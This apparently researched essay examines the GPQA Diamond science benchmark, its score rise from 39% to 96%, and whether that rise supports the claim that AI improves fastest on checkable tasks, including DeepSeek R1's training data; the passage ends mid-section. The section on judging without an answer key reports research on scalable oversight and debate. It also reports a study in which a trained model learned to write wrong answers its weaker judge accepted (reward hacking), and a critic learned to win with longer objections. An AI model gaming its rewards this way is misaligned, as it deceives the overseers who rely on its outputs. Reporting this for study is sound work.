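# What multiple-choice science benchmarks show about checkability and AI progress

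## GPQA Diamond, its rising scores and the claim they are used to test

GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of 198 questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written at the level of a doctoral student in the subject. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, called distractors. David Rein and seven colleagues released the test in 2023 as the hardest part of a larger collection, GPQA ("A Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark"). Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, report their scores on it when they announce a new model, and independent evaluators also run it. GPT-4, OpenAI's main model in 2023, got about 39% of the questions right. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, gets about 96%.

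Much of that rise came after developers began training models with reinforcement learning, a method that works well when a program can grade the model's answers. People therefore cite the scores as evidence in a debate over which kinds of work AI will master first.

### How specialists built the test

The question writers held a PhD in their field or were working towards one. Each wrote a question, its four options and the correct answer. A second specialist in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback, the writer revised it once, and a third specialist tried the revised version. Three skilled people from outside the field then attempted it with full access to the web. They were offered large bonuses for correct answers and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The project cost about $120,000, and the experts earned close to $100 an hour. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form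 Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection contains 448 questions. The correct answers are stored as an answer key, so a program can mark any set of responses.

The Diamond set keeps 198 of these questions. A question qualified only if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other afterwards described a clear mistake of their own. It also qualified only if at most one of the three non-experts got it right, according to *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from Vals AI, a company that tests models independently.

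In a sample question published by Vals AI, the candidate must pick the energy difference that would let an experimenter tell apart two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A short-lived state has an uncertain energy, with a spread of roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime. For the shorter-lived state that is about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts, so only the first option is large enough. A physicist can work this out in a minute, but someone without the physics has no basis for choosing among the four numbers.

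Rein and his colleagues wanted that gap because they were making material for research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose answers the supervisor cannot verify. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of safety benchmarks, records their hope that such experiments would help people "reliably get truthful information from AI systems that surpass human capabilities". Such an experiment needs a human judge who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and an experimenter who has the true answer and can check whether the judge reached it with the AI's help. The failed web searches show that non-experts can serve as the judges, and the experts' answer key gives the experimenter the true answers.

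### Human scores

The human scores that writers quote beside model scores come from different people and different sets of questions. On the wider, unfiltered set, experts answered 65% correctly and non-experts 34%, where blind guessing would give 25%. The test's makers found that in about a quarter of the experts' wrong answers, the expert had explained how they made the mistake. Counting those answers as correct adds about 9 points and raises the expert score to 74%. The makers use 74% as an estimate of the share of questions in that set whose answers experts agree on.

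The 65% and 34% figures do not come from the Diamond set, although Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, another independent results page, prints both next to the Diamond scores. The rule for selecting the 198 Diamond questions limits what the people who vetted them could have scored. The non-experts cannot have scored above 33%, because a question was excluded if at least two of the three answered it correctly, and the experts cannot have scored below 50%. Those people's answers decided which questions got in, so their scores on the set are weak evidence of how a new group of experts would do.

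*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its model o1, reports that the company recruited a new group of people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that o1 beat them. o1 scored 77.3% in a single attempt and 78.0% by majority vote, so the PhDs must have averaged less than that. OpenAI cautioned that the result does not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects. OpenAI also made the comparison itself, to launch a product.

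### Training terms

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Reinforcement learning comes later. In the form that matters here, reinforcement learning with automatic rewards, the model receives a problem and makes many attempts at it, which differ because the model picks its words with some randomness. A program then marks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final answer with a stored one or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. In the simplest textbook version, each attempt changes the model's parameters in proportion to

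(r − b) ∇ log p

where p is the probability the model gave to that attempt, r is its reward, b is the average reward on the problem, and ∇ (the gradient) is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise log p. Better-than-average attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely. If every attempt passes, or every one fails, r equals b and the model learns nothing from the problem. No person has to read any of the attempts, so a developer can run the loop over as many problems as it has answers and computers for.

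A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its final answer. It helps because a model produces text a word at a time and can use each written step to produce the next. Evaluators usually ask for it. Vals AI's prompt tells the model to reason step by step and finish with a fixed phrase and a letter. A pattern-matching program then extracts the letter, and the working is not marked. Answers in the wrong format can also lose marks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, recorded scores of 13% to 15% for three older models, well below blind guessing, because they failed to give their letter in the required form.

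A reasoning model has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's o1, announced on 12 September 2024, made such models widely known. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning taught o1 to recognize and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that was failing. Its accuracy rose with more computing power, both in training and when answering. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%. Taking the majority answer of 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by 5.5 points but o1's by only 0.7, perhaps because one long attempt already gained most of what repeated attempts could add. OpenAI did not list the problems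 it trained o1 on.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table gives overall scores as percentages of the 198 questions and shows who measured them. Zollicoffer and colleagues restate the GPT-4 score, which dates from the test's release.

| Model released | Model (developer) | Score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 39 | Independent: the test's makers |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 50.6 | Developer |
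| September 2024, as a preview | o1 (OpenAI) | 77.3 | Developer |
| September 2024, as a preview | o1 (OpenAI) | 73.2 | Independent: Vals AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.7 | Independent: Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 84.1 | Independent: Vals AI |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.0 | Independent: Epoch AI |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 84.5 | Independent: Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 91.7 | Independent: Vals AI |
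| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 95.5 | Independent: Vals AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.3 | Independent: Artificial Analysis |

GPT-4 missed about 121 of the 198 questions, GPT-4o 98, o1 45 by OpenAI's own figure, GPT-5 31 and GPT-6 Astra 7. The largest gain in percentage points was from GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, to o1, a reasoning model.

Developers have an interest in reporting high scores, but outsiders can mostly reproduce them. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own runs for the best models of eight developers and found small gaps, none statistically significant (85.7% published against 84.5% measured for GPT-5, 87.5% against 87.0% for Grok 4, and 71.5% against 71.7% for DeepSeek R1). However, Epoch AI's measurements have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison would have missed an exaggeration of less than about four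 points. The gap was larger for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic claimed 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3, over 16 runs and attributed the difference to evaluation settings such as the wording of the prompt. For 2026 models, There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond*, a second-hand aggregator of benchmark results, lists developer-reported scores of 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 94.4% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Vals AI measured a slightly higher score for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

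### Sampling error and errors in the answer key

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so its scores are subject to sampling error. If a model would answer a proportion p of all such questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n of them is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With n = 198, this is 3.6 points at a score of 50% and 1.4 points at 96%. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so a score of 50% is consistent with a true rate between about 43% and 57%. The 27-point jump from GPT-4o to o1 is nearly six times the standard error of the difference, which is too large to be luck. The gaps between the leading models, however, are smaller than the sampling error. On Vals AI's list, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 95.45%, leads GPT-5.6 Sol, at 95.20%, by half a question. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3% on its second-highest effort setting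 and 96.1% on the highest. Running a model many times, as Epoch AI does, averages out the model's own randomness but does not reduce the error that comes from using these particular 198 questions.

At high scores, mistakes in the answer key matter as much as sampling error. The test's makers estimated that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond questions are sound, and thought the upper end more likely. One quantum-computing question contains a misused term and a wrong coefficient, although an expert could still find the intended option by elimination. Once a model's score passes the share of sound questions, further gains mean that the model is getting better at guessing the question writers' mistakes.

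Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tried to find such mistakes without consulting experts. Item response theory is the statistical method behind many standardised exams. It models the chance that a candidate of ability θ answers a question correctly as

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones, c is the floor that guessing provides, and d is the ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily able candidate matches the key. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks and estimated each model's ability. For every question they then asked whether the answers fitted better with a ceiling of 1 or a ceiling of 0. A ceiling of 0 wins when abler models move away from the stored answer, and that pattern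 suggests a faulty key. Over the seven benchmarks together, 81% of the questions flagged in this way turned out to have a wrong key or no single right answer, against 3% of the rest.

Those verdicts came from a strong language model that weighed the judgements of several others, and Land and Bikel did not trust this procedure on GPQA. They counted every GPQA key as correct because non-experts could not easily check them, so their audit does not show how many of the keys are wrong. A low ceiling may also mean that a question is too hard for the strongest models rather than that its key is wrong, and telling the two apart takes a specialist in the subject. GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven questions, so seven wrong keys could account for all of its errors.

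Epoch AI chose GPQA Diamond as one of its first benchmarks partly because it was not yet saturated, meaning that scores still had room to rise. Vals AI has since archived the test and stopped running it on new models because performance "has saturated". The fifteen best models on its list are within 2.8 percentage points of one another, a difference of five and a half questions.

Two larger multiple-choice tests often appear alongside GPQA Diamond. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge exam MMLU, has about 12,000 questions in 14 subject areas, with ten options each. *SuperGPQA* (2025) has 26,529 questions in 285 graduate subfields, with an average of 9.67 options each.

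The checkability thesis is the claim that AI improves fastest, through reinforcement learning, on tasks whose results a program can check. A program can mark GPQA Diamond against its answer key, but the test's makers chose questions whose correct answers a capable non-expert could not identify with half an hour and a search engine. Does the rise in scores from 39% to 96% support the thesis, and if so, how strongly?

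## In what sense the questions can be checked, and what each sense predicts

Whether the rise from 39% to 96% supports the checkability thesis depends on what counts as checking an answer. Two well-known 2025 statements of the thesis define checking by listing conditions a task must meet.

### Verifier's law and Karpathy's version

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, starts by observing that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A Sudoku takes a long time to fill in and almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and some claims take longer to check than to make. Proposing a new diet takes one sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years.

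From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law. The ease of training AI to do a task, he writes, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and he expects AI to solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability down into five criteria:

- Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
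- Scalable to verify: a checker can handle many solutions at once.
- Low noise: the checker's verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
- Continuous reward: the checker can rank many solutions to the same problem, so that it does more than pass or fail each one.

Wei's main argument for the law is that a neural network learns most when these conditions hold, because developers can then make many informative updates to it. A fast, accurate checker supplies many correct rewards.

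Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, published a shorter version in November 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. Karpathy treats verifiability as the best predictor of what neural networks will learn to do well, and describes it as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something. The practice environment must be resettable, so the model can start a new attempt, efficient, so it can make many attempts, and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one.

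### The five criteria applied to GPQA Diamond

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, nobody needs mathematical skill to mark a competition problem, and a good set of test cases does the same for a programming exercise. Preparation does not always help this much. A list of famous Dutch footballers would help someone mark answers to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but they would still have to look up the less famous ones. For GPQA, the preparation consisted of paying specialists to write and vet the questions, and the result is one stored letter per question.

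GPQA Diamond largely meets the criterion of objective truth because of the rule its makers used to choose the questions, although some of the stored answers may be wrong. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that if the right answer is partly a matter of opinion, no program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can mark the whole task perfectly.

Marking is fast and scalable only with an answer key, which lets a program mark each answer by comparing two letters. Without the key, specialists would have to do the marking. At about $100 an hour, the rate for GPQA's specialists, ten minutes' marking for each of a million training attempts would cost about $17 million.

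The answer key is a noisy training signal, because with four options a model can pick the right letter for a bad reason or for no reason. Suppose a model can work out 60% of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. It will be rewarded on 70% of its attempts, and one in seven of those will be a lucky guess. Training then reinforces the poor reasoning in the lucky guesses along with the good reasoning in the other rewarded attempts. Maths problems with numerical answers have much less of this noise, because blind guesses are almost never right.

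GPQA Diamond does not provide a continuous reward, because each answer is scored as right or wrong and a near miss gets no more credit than nonsense. Wei notes that most benchmarks have this defect and that averaging over many examples produces a continuous score. That average lets a developer rank two models, but not two wrong answers to the same question.

With its answer key, GPQA Diamond does well on Wei's criteria of truth, speed and scale, fairly well on noise and badly on continuous reward. Most of the tests Wei has in mind have a similar profile. GPQA Diamond also meets Karpathy's conditions, since a model can attempt a written question as often as the developer likes and a program can score every attempt. It is therefore a verifiable task on either definition.

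### Grading with the key, checking without it, and making more questions

That conclusion covers only how the 198 questions are marked, not how a model would learn to answer them. Wei's favourite example of his law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better solutions to a single problem, such as finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. Training on the problem does no harm there, because the goal is the solution itself. Training on the GPQA Diamond questions would defeat their purpose, because a model could memorise the 198 letters of the answer key and score 100% without knowing any science.

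"Checkable" can mean three things. It can mean that a program can grade an answer using the key, which is clearly true of GPQA Diamond. It can mean that someone can establish that an answer is right without the key. Or it can mean that developers can obtain enough other questions with keys to train on.

The supply of questions depends mostly on money and standards. GPQA cost roughly $270 a question. At that rate, 10,000 new questions would cost $2.7 million, which a large AI company could afford. Large collections of questions with answer keys also exist, such as SuperGPQA. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of automatic marking, uses another called WebInstruct-Verified, which covers general science. But cheaper questions are less likely to have been tested by several specialists.

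GPQA differs from most of Wei's examples when the checker doesn't have the answer key. To confirm the answer to the sample question about two quantum states, a checker must do the same calculation as someone solving it. For questions that require long web searches, by contrast, a checker can look up a proposed answer directly. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) compares the number of searches and other tool calls that models need to find answers and to check them. On most of the tests, checking took less effort than finding, and the difference grew as the questions got harder.

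### Experiments in judging without the key

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how well language models check answers to nine sets of problems, including GPQA. They used 37 models. One model, the solver, answered a problem. Another, the verifier, read the problem and the answer and ruled the answer correct or incorrect without seeing the key. Lu and colleagues summarised the result as

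verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

where precision is the share of accepted answers that are in fact correct. The gain shows how much more accurate the solver would become if it kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Suppose that a solver gets 60% of problems right, and that the verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it accepts 54 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Precision is then 77% and the gain is 17 points. A verifier that shares the solver's misconceptions will accept wrong answers about as readily as right ones, and its gain will be close to zero.

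The verifiers were most useful on Sudoku, a type of logic puzzle and two sets of school mathematics problems. GPQA was in the less verifiable group, along with general exam questions and tests of common sense. Lu and colleagues explain that verifying an answer to these questions takes essentially the same knowledge as solving them. They used open models with at most 72 billion parameters and did not test whether much stronger models would do better.

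Checking answers without the key may get harder as models improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers without a key. They pooled GPQA Diamond with two tests of logical reading, 901 questions in all, and also used mathematics and general knowledge questions. Verifiers caught a smaller share of the mistakes when a stronger model had made them. *Mind the Gap* (2024) reports the same pattern. With a fixed verifier, checking helped less as the answering model grew, and having a small model check a larger one was not guaranteed to help. If the pattern holds for GPQA Diamond, the errors that remain as scores rise will be harder to catch, because they are the ones that fooled a very capable solver.

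Some evidence points the other way. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that models can recognise a correct fact better than they can produce it. This advantage appeared only when the models had some exposure to the facts in training, so it is not a general ability to check unfamiliar science.

Other researchers have tried to help the judge through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran debates on nine tasks with 128 questions each. For GPQA, they offered only the correct answer and one random distractor, so guessing would score 50%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, then one of Google's stronger models, played both debaters over three rounds, and four models of varying strength served as judges. Each judge also answered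 the questions unaided. In a third arrangement, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser told to defend either the right or the wrong answer.

Kenton and colleagues report the results for GPQA together with four other tests on which judge and debaters had the same information. Debate beat consultancy but barely beat the judges' unaided answers. Compared with answering alone, GPT-3.5 did better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself. The researchers also looked at advisers who defended the answer they preferred. These advisers chose correctly on 84% of the questions, but the judges found them just as convincing when they were wrong. Rewarding advisers for convincing such judges would reinforce the advisers' mistakes.

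Debate helped more on a second version of GPQA, in which the debaters could quote from the specialists' written explanation of the answer but the judge could not read it. Most judges did better with debate than alone, and better still when they could read the explanation themselves. The gain from debate depended on an expert having already written that explanation.

Results with human judges are no more encouraging. Researchers have paired non-experts with language models since at least *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), which used specialised exam questions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants saw GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions and then gave their own. They scored 51% and the model scored 52%. When they chose a different answer from the model's, theirs was right 33% of the time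 and the model's 39%.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a clearer benefit. They ran five experiments with 507 non-experts on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With a single adviser it barely changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%. Accuracy before the debate was low because Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy after the debate was not much better than a coin flip. If about a hundred people took part in the debate experiment, the standard error is about 5 points, so 57.6%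 is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%.

When language models were the judges in the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not statistically significant. Both models could evidently answer most of the questions correctly without debate.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such uneven results. They tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge on programming and logic puzzles, with a critic that could agree or disagree with the proposed answer. The critic helped in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong answers. In those pairings, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, and the judge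 checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge mostly relied on its word instead of checking it. A judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through a counterexample, but testing an objection about a chemical reaction may take knowledge that the judge lacks. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their finding extends to such fields.

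The experiments so far concern only judging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a model trained on competition-style mathematics problems. The first was rewarded according to an answer key. The second was rewarded by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller and weaker model that could solve only 66.7% of the test problems itself and never saw the key. The third had the same judge, which also read a critic's objections.

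| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Answer key | 77.3% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |

The model started slightly below its judge's 66.7%, so training without the answer key produced more than half of the improvement that training with it did. But as training went on, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking, and its accuracy fell. A critic delayed this, but only after the researchers limited the length of its objections, because it had learned to win by writing longer ones. The researchers used the answer key to see when accuracy peaked, and a developer without one would not have known when to stop training.

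These experiments show that weaker judges struggle to check specialist answers without an answer key, and that debate helps them only a little and only in some conditions. Training a model on such a judge's verdicts can still work for a while, at least in mathematics. An answer key is therefore an advantage in training, but a model can make some progress without one.

### Four hypotheses about the rise

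Each sense of checking fits a different account of why the scores went up. A fourth account gives checking no special role.

According to the rewards hypothesis, progress follows the rewards that developers actually used in training. Willison also quoted Karpathy's review of 2025, in which Karpathy describes reinforcement learning with automatically verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training and gives maths and code puzzles as examples. If the hypothesis is right, GPQA scores could rise because developers trained on science questions with answer keys, or because skills learned on maths and code transferred to science.

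According to the answer-key hypothesis, the most straightforward reading of Wei's law, AI will improve at any kind of question that can have an answer key. If a program can mark the answers, developers will sooner or later collect more such questions and train on them, whatever the subject.

Under the re-checking hypothesis, whether a question can be checked depends on its content. A model can work through a physics problem step by step, notice that a number looks wrong and try again, but it cannot do this with a fact that it either remembers or does not. Lu and colleagues found some support for this mechanism by searching models' answers for phrases such as "let me check". They found signs of self-checking in 96% of the answers by Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, and 1% to 2% of those by two older families.

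According to the general-capability hypothesis, models improved at almost everything because developers used more data, larger networks and better methods. If so, checking might have helped, but GPQA scores would have risen without it.

| Hypothesis | What it predicts for GPQA Diamond, besides a higher total score |
|---|---|
| Rewards used in training | Gains are largest in the subjects and formats closest to the training problems, and follow soon after developers begin training on them |
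| Answer key is enough | Gains are similar in all subjects, and other tests with keys rise too, while science tasks without keys lag |
| Content can be re-checked | Questions that need calculation or several steps of reasoning improve more than questions that need a remembered fact |
| General capability | Scores also rise among models without reasoning training, and science tasks without keys improve at a similar rate |

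The hypotheses can overlap. Developers may have trained on science questions because those questions had answer keys, and the training may have worked best on questions that require calculation. It still makes sense to ask which hypothesis explains most of the rise.

### How much the rise can say about them

All four hypotheses predict that GPQA scores would go up, so the fact that they did is weak evidence for any one of them. Bayes' rule shows how weak. To compare hypothesis A with hypothesis B, one multiplies the odds between them by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better A predicted the evidence than B did:

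new odds = old odds × P(evidence if A is true) / P(evidence if B is true)

Suppose a reader starts with even odds between the answer-key hypothesis and the general-capability hypothesis, and thinks a large rise had a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.8 under the second. The numbers in this passage are illustrative. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so the odds move from 1 to 1.125 and the probability of the answer-key hypothesis rises from 50% to 53%.

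If the scores had stayed flat, the probability of the answer-key hypothesis would have changed more, falling from 50% to 33%, because a flat result has a probability of 0.1 under that hypothesis and 0.2 under general capability. GPQA Diamond could have provided quite strong evidence against the answer-key hypothesis, but never strong evidence for it.

A finding that the two hypotheses predict differently shifts the odds much more. If the reader next learns something twice as likely under the answer-key hypothesis as under general capability, the odds in favor of the answer-key hypothesis double from 1.125 to 2.25, and its probability rises from 53% to 69%.

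The same method works for all four hypotheses at once. You multiply each one's starting probability by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. In this example, the second piece of evidence is a finding that scores improved much more on calculation questions than on recall questions.

| Hypothesis | Start | Probability of a large rise | After the rise | Probability of the calculation finding | After both |
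|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards used | 25% | 0.85 | 25% | 0.4 | 22% |
| Answer key | 25% | 0.90 | 26% | 0.2 | 12% |
| Re-checking | 25% | 0.85 | 25% | 0.8 | 45% |
| General capability | 25% | 0.80 | 24% | 0.4 | 21% |

The rise barely changes the probabilities, while the second finding nearly doubles the probability of re-checking. Re-checking is still slightly less likely than the other three combined.

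This method is easy to misuse by counting the same evidence several times. Scores on other multiple-choice tests have risen along with GPQA scores, but whatever raised one score probably raised the others, so after the first rise, the rest add little information. If a reader treated ten such rises as separate evidence, each with a ratio of 1.125, the probability would climb from 50% to about 76%.

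### Which tasks get measured

Wei supports his law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. He also says that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet his first four criteria, and that a benchmark that didn't would "struggle to become popular". This weakens his evidence, because if researchers build tests almost entirely from checkable tasks, nearly every solved test will involve a checkable task, whether or not AI improves faster on such tasks.

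Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, and half of them are checkable. Researchers have built one benchmark for each of 40 checkable kinds and 5 uncheckable kinds, and AI has solved 80% of the benchmarks in each group. Then 32 of the 36 solved benchmarks, or 89%, are for checkable tasks, even though AI did equally well on both groups. The imbalance arises because 45 of the uncheckable kinds have no benchmark, compared with 10 of the checkable kinds.

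The rule for choosing GPQA Diamond's questions had a similar effect, since it left out the parts of graduate science that fail Wei's criterion of objective truth. The experiments on judging without a key have this limitation too, because researchers need questions with known answers to measure how often a judge is right. Zhou and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues both say they chose verifiable problems for this reason.

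Defenders of the checkability thesis have several replies. Besides listing benchmarks, Wei explains why fast and accurate rewards should make training work better. That explanation includes answer keys, so he would expect progress on GPQA even though outsiders can say little about its answers. Some evidence also comes from outside the popular tests. Elasky and colleagues list graduate-level science among the verifiable fields in which AI now rivals the best people, and say that it lags in creative writing and in designing scientific experiments, where developers have to rely on ratings by people or by other models. The training experiment by Kenton and colleagues avoids the selection problem. It compared an answer key with a weaker judge on the same problems, starting from the same model, and training with the key gave a result 4.7 points higher.

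That experiment is the best of these replies because only the source of the reward differed. It shows that an answer key helps in competition mathematics, but not how much one helps in chemistry or biology, and a 4.7-point gap cannot by itself account for a 57-point rise. The comparison with creative writing and experiment design is harder to interpret, because no common scale relates a percentage on GPQA Diamond to a rating of an experimental plan. The law's wording also protects it from some counterexamples. Wei expects AI to solve tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify, so if a checkable task remained unsolved for years, a defender could say that it was not yet possible. His claim that training is easier in proportion to verifiability is more open to counterexamples, and testing it requires tasks that differ in checkability but are otherwise alike.

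## Whether the models were trained on multiple-choice science questions

At least one model that scored above 70% on GPQA Diamond, the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, was trained on thousands of multiple-choice science questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes the training data. R1 is the best-documented case because the makers of a rival model released the same month deliberately left out multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI did not list the problems it used for o1.

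### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek built two reasoning models from V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. It trained R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning, using automatic rewards. For R1, it alternated between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked answers. R1's last stage also included 66,000 general questions, such as creative writing tasks, and other models scored its answers. The reasoning questions for reinforcement learning came in four groups, and a program could mark the answers to all of them.

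| Group | Questions | What the model must produce | How the program marks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation | Compares it with the stored answer |
| Code | 17,000 | A working program | Runs it against hidden test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | The letter of one option | Compares it with the stored letter |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number | Compares it with the stored answer |

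Science made up just over a quarter of these 80,000 questions, not counting 8,000 bug-fixing problems that DeepSeek mentions but leaves out of its table. Each science question had between four and eight options. Chemistry accounted for 46.5% of them, biology for 30.7%, physics for 15.5% and other subjects, such as medicine, for 7.3%. That makes about 10,200 chemistry questions and 3,400 physics questions. If progress follows the rewards developers used, R1 should have gained more in chemistry than in physics.

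In the summary of its report, DeepSeek lists "mathematics, coding competitions, and STEM fields" as examples of verifiable tasks. The science questions are verifiable because they came with an answer key. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs, which have no stored answer to compare against, because their correctness is hard to determine.

DeepSeek's 22,000 science questions probably cost much less per question than GPQA's. At GPQA's rate of roughly $270 a question, they would have cost about $5.9 million, whereas DeepSeek estimates that the computing for R1-Zero and R1 together cost $294,000. DeepSeek took the science examples for its supervised fine-tuning from public textbooks and online repositories.

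The published figures leave some doubt about how much the model practiced on each group of questions. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions counting repeats. DeepSeek describes this as 1.6 passes through the data, which implies a pool of about 208,000 questions, more than twice the 80,000 reasoning questions it lists. Either the list is incomplete or DeepSeek counted passes another way, so science questions may not have made up a quarter of the actual training.

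### GPQA Diamond scores at each stage

DeepSeek tested its models on GPQA Diamond at every stage, with 64 attempts at each question. It also tested DeepSeek-V3, a chat model it had made from V3-Base by conventional methods.

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | V3-Base with conventional post-training | 59.1% |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base with reinforcement learning only | 75.8% |
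| R1, stage 1 | V3-Base fine-tuned on a few thousand worked examples | 66.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Stage 1 with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems | 70.7% |
| R1, stage 3 | V3-Base fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, many of them written by stage 2 | 71.2% |
| R1 | Stage 3 with reinforcement learning on reasoning and general questions | 71.5% |

The 16.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero is the largest in the table, but it doesn't directly measure the gain from reinforcement learning. Both models were trained from V3-Base, and DeepSeek gives no GPQA score for that model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder general-knowledge exam, V3-Base scored 64.4% and V3 scored 75.9%, so conventional post-training added 11.5 points. If it also helped on GPQA Diamond, V3-Base would have scored below V3's 59.1%, and reinforcement learning would have added more than 16.7 points.

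R1-Zero scored 68.9% on MMLU-Pro, below V3, even though it was trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions. R1-Zero follows formatting instructions poorly, which may have lowered its score, but the result suggests that such training does not raise scores on every multiple-choice benchmark.

Reinforcement learning raised R1's score from 66.1% to 70.7% between stages 1 and 2 of its training. DeepSeek then had the stage 2 model write out solutions, kept the correct ones and used them to fine-tune a fresh copy of V3-Base. That copy, stage 3, reached 71.2% without any reinforcement learning of its own. Only about 10,000 of the 800,000 training examples were science questions, while about 395,000 were mathematics.

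DeepSeek attributes R1's advantage over V3 on knowledge tests, including GPQA Diamond, mainly to better accuracy on science and technical questions, which it credits to large-scale reinforcement learning. However, no two models in the table differ only in whether they trained on the science questions. The training mixture also included mathematics, code and logic, and their share of the gain is unknown.

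Leaked test questions are another possible source of error. DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a run of ten words or word fragments with a test question or its solution. It concedes that this filter misses paraphrases and that tests released before 2024, which include GPQA (2023), may be contaminated.

### From a marked letter to a change in the model

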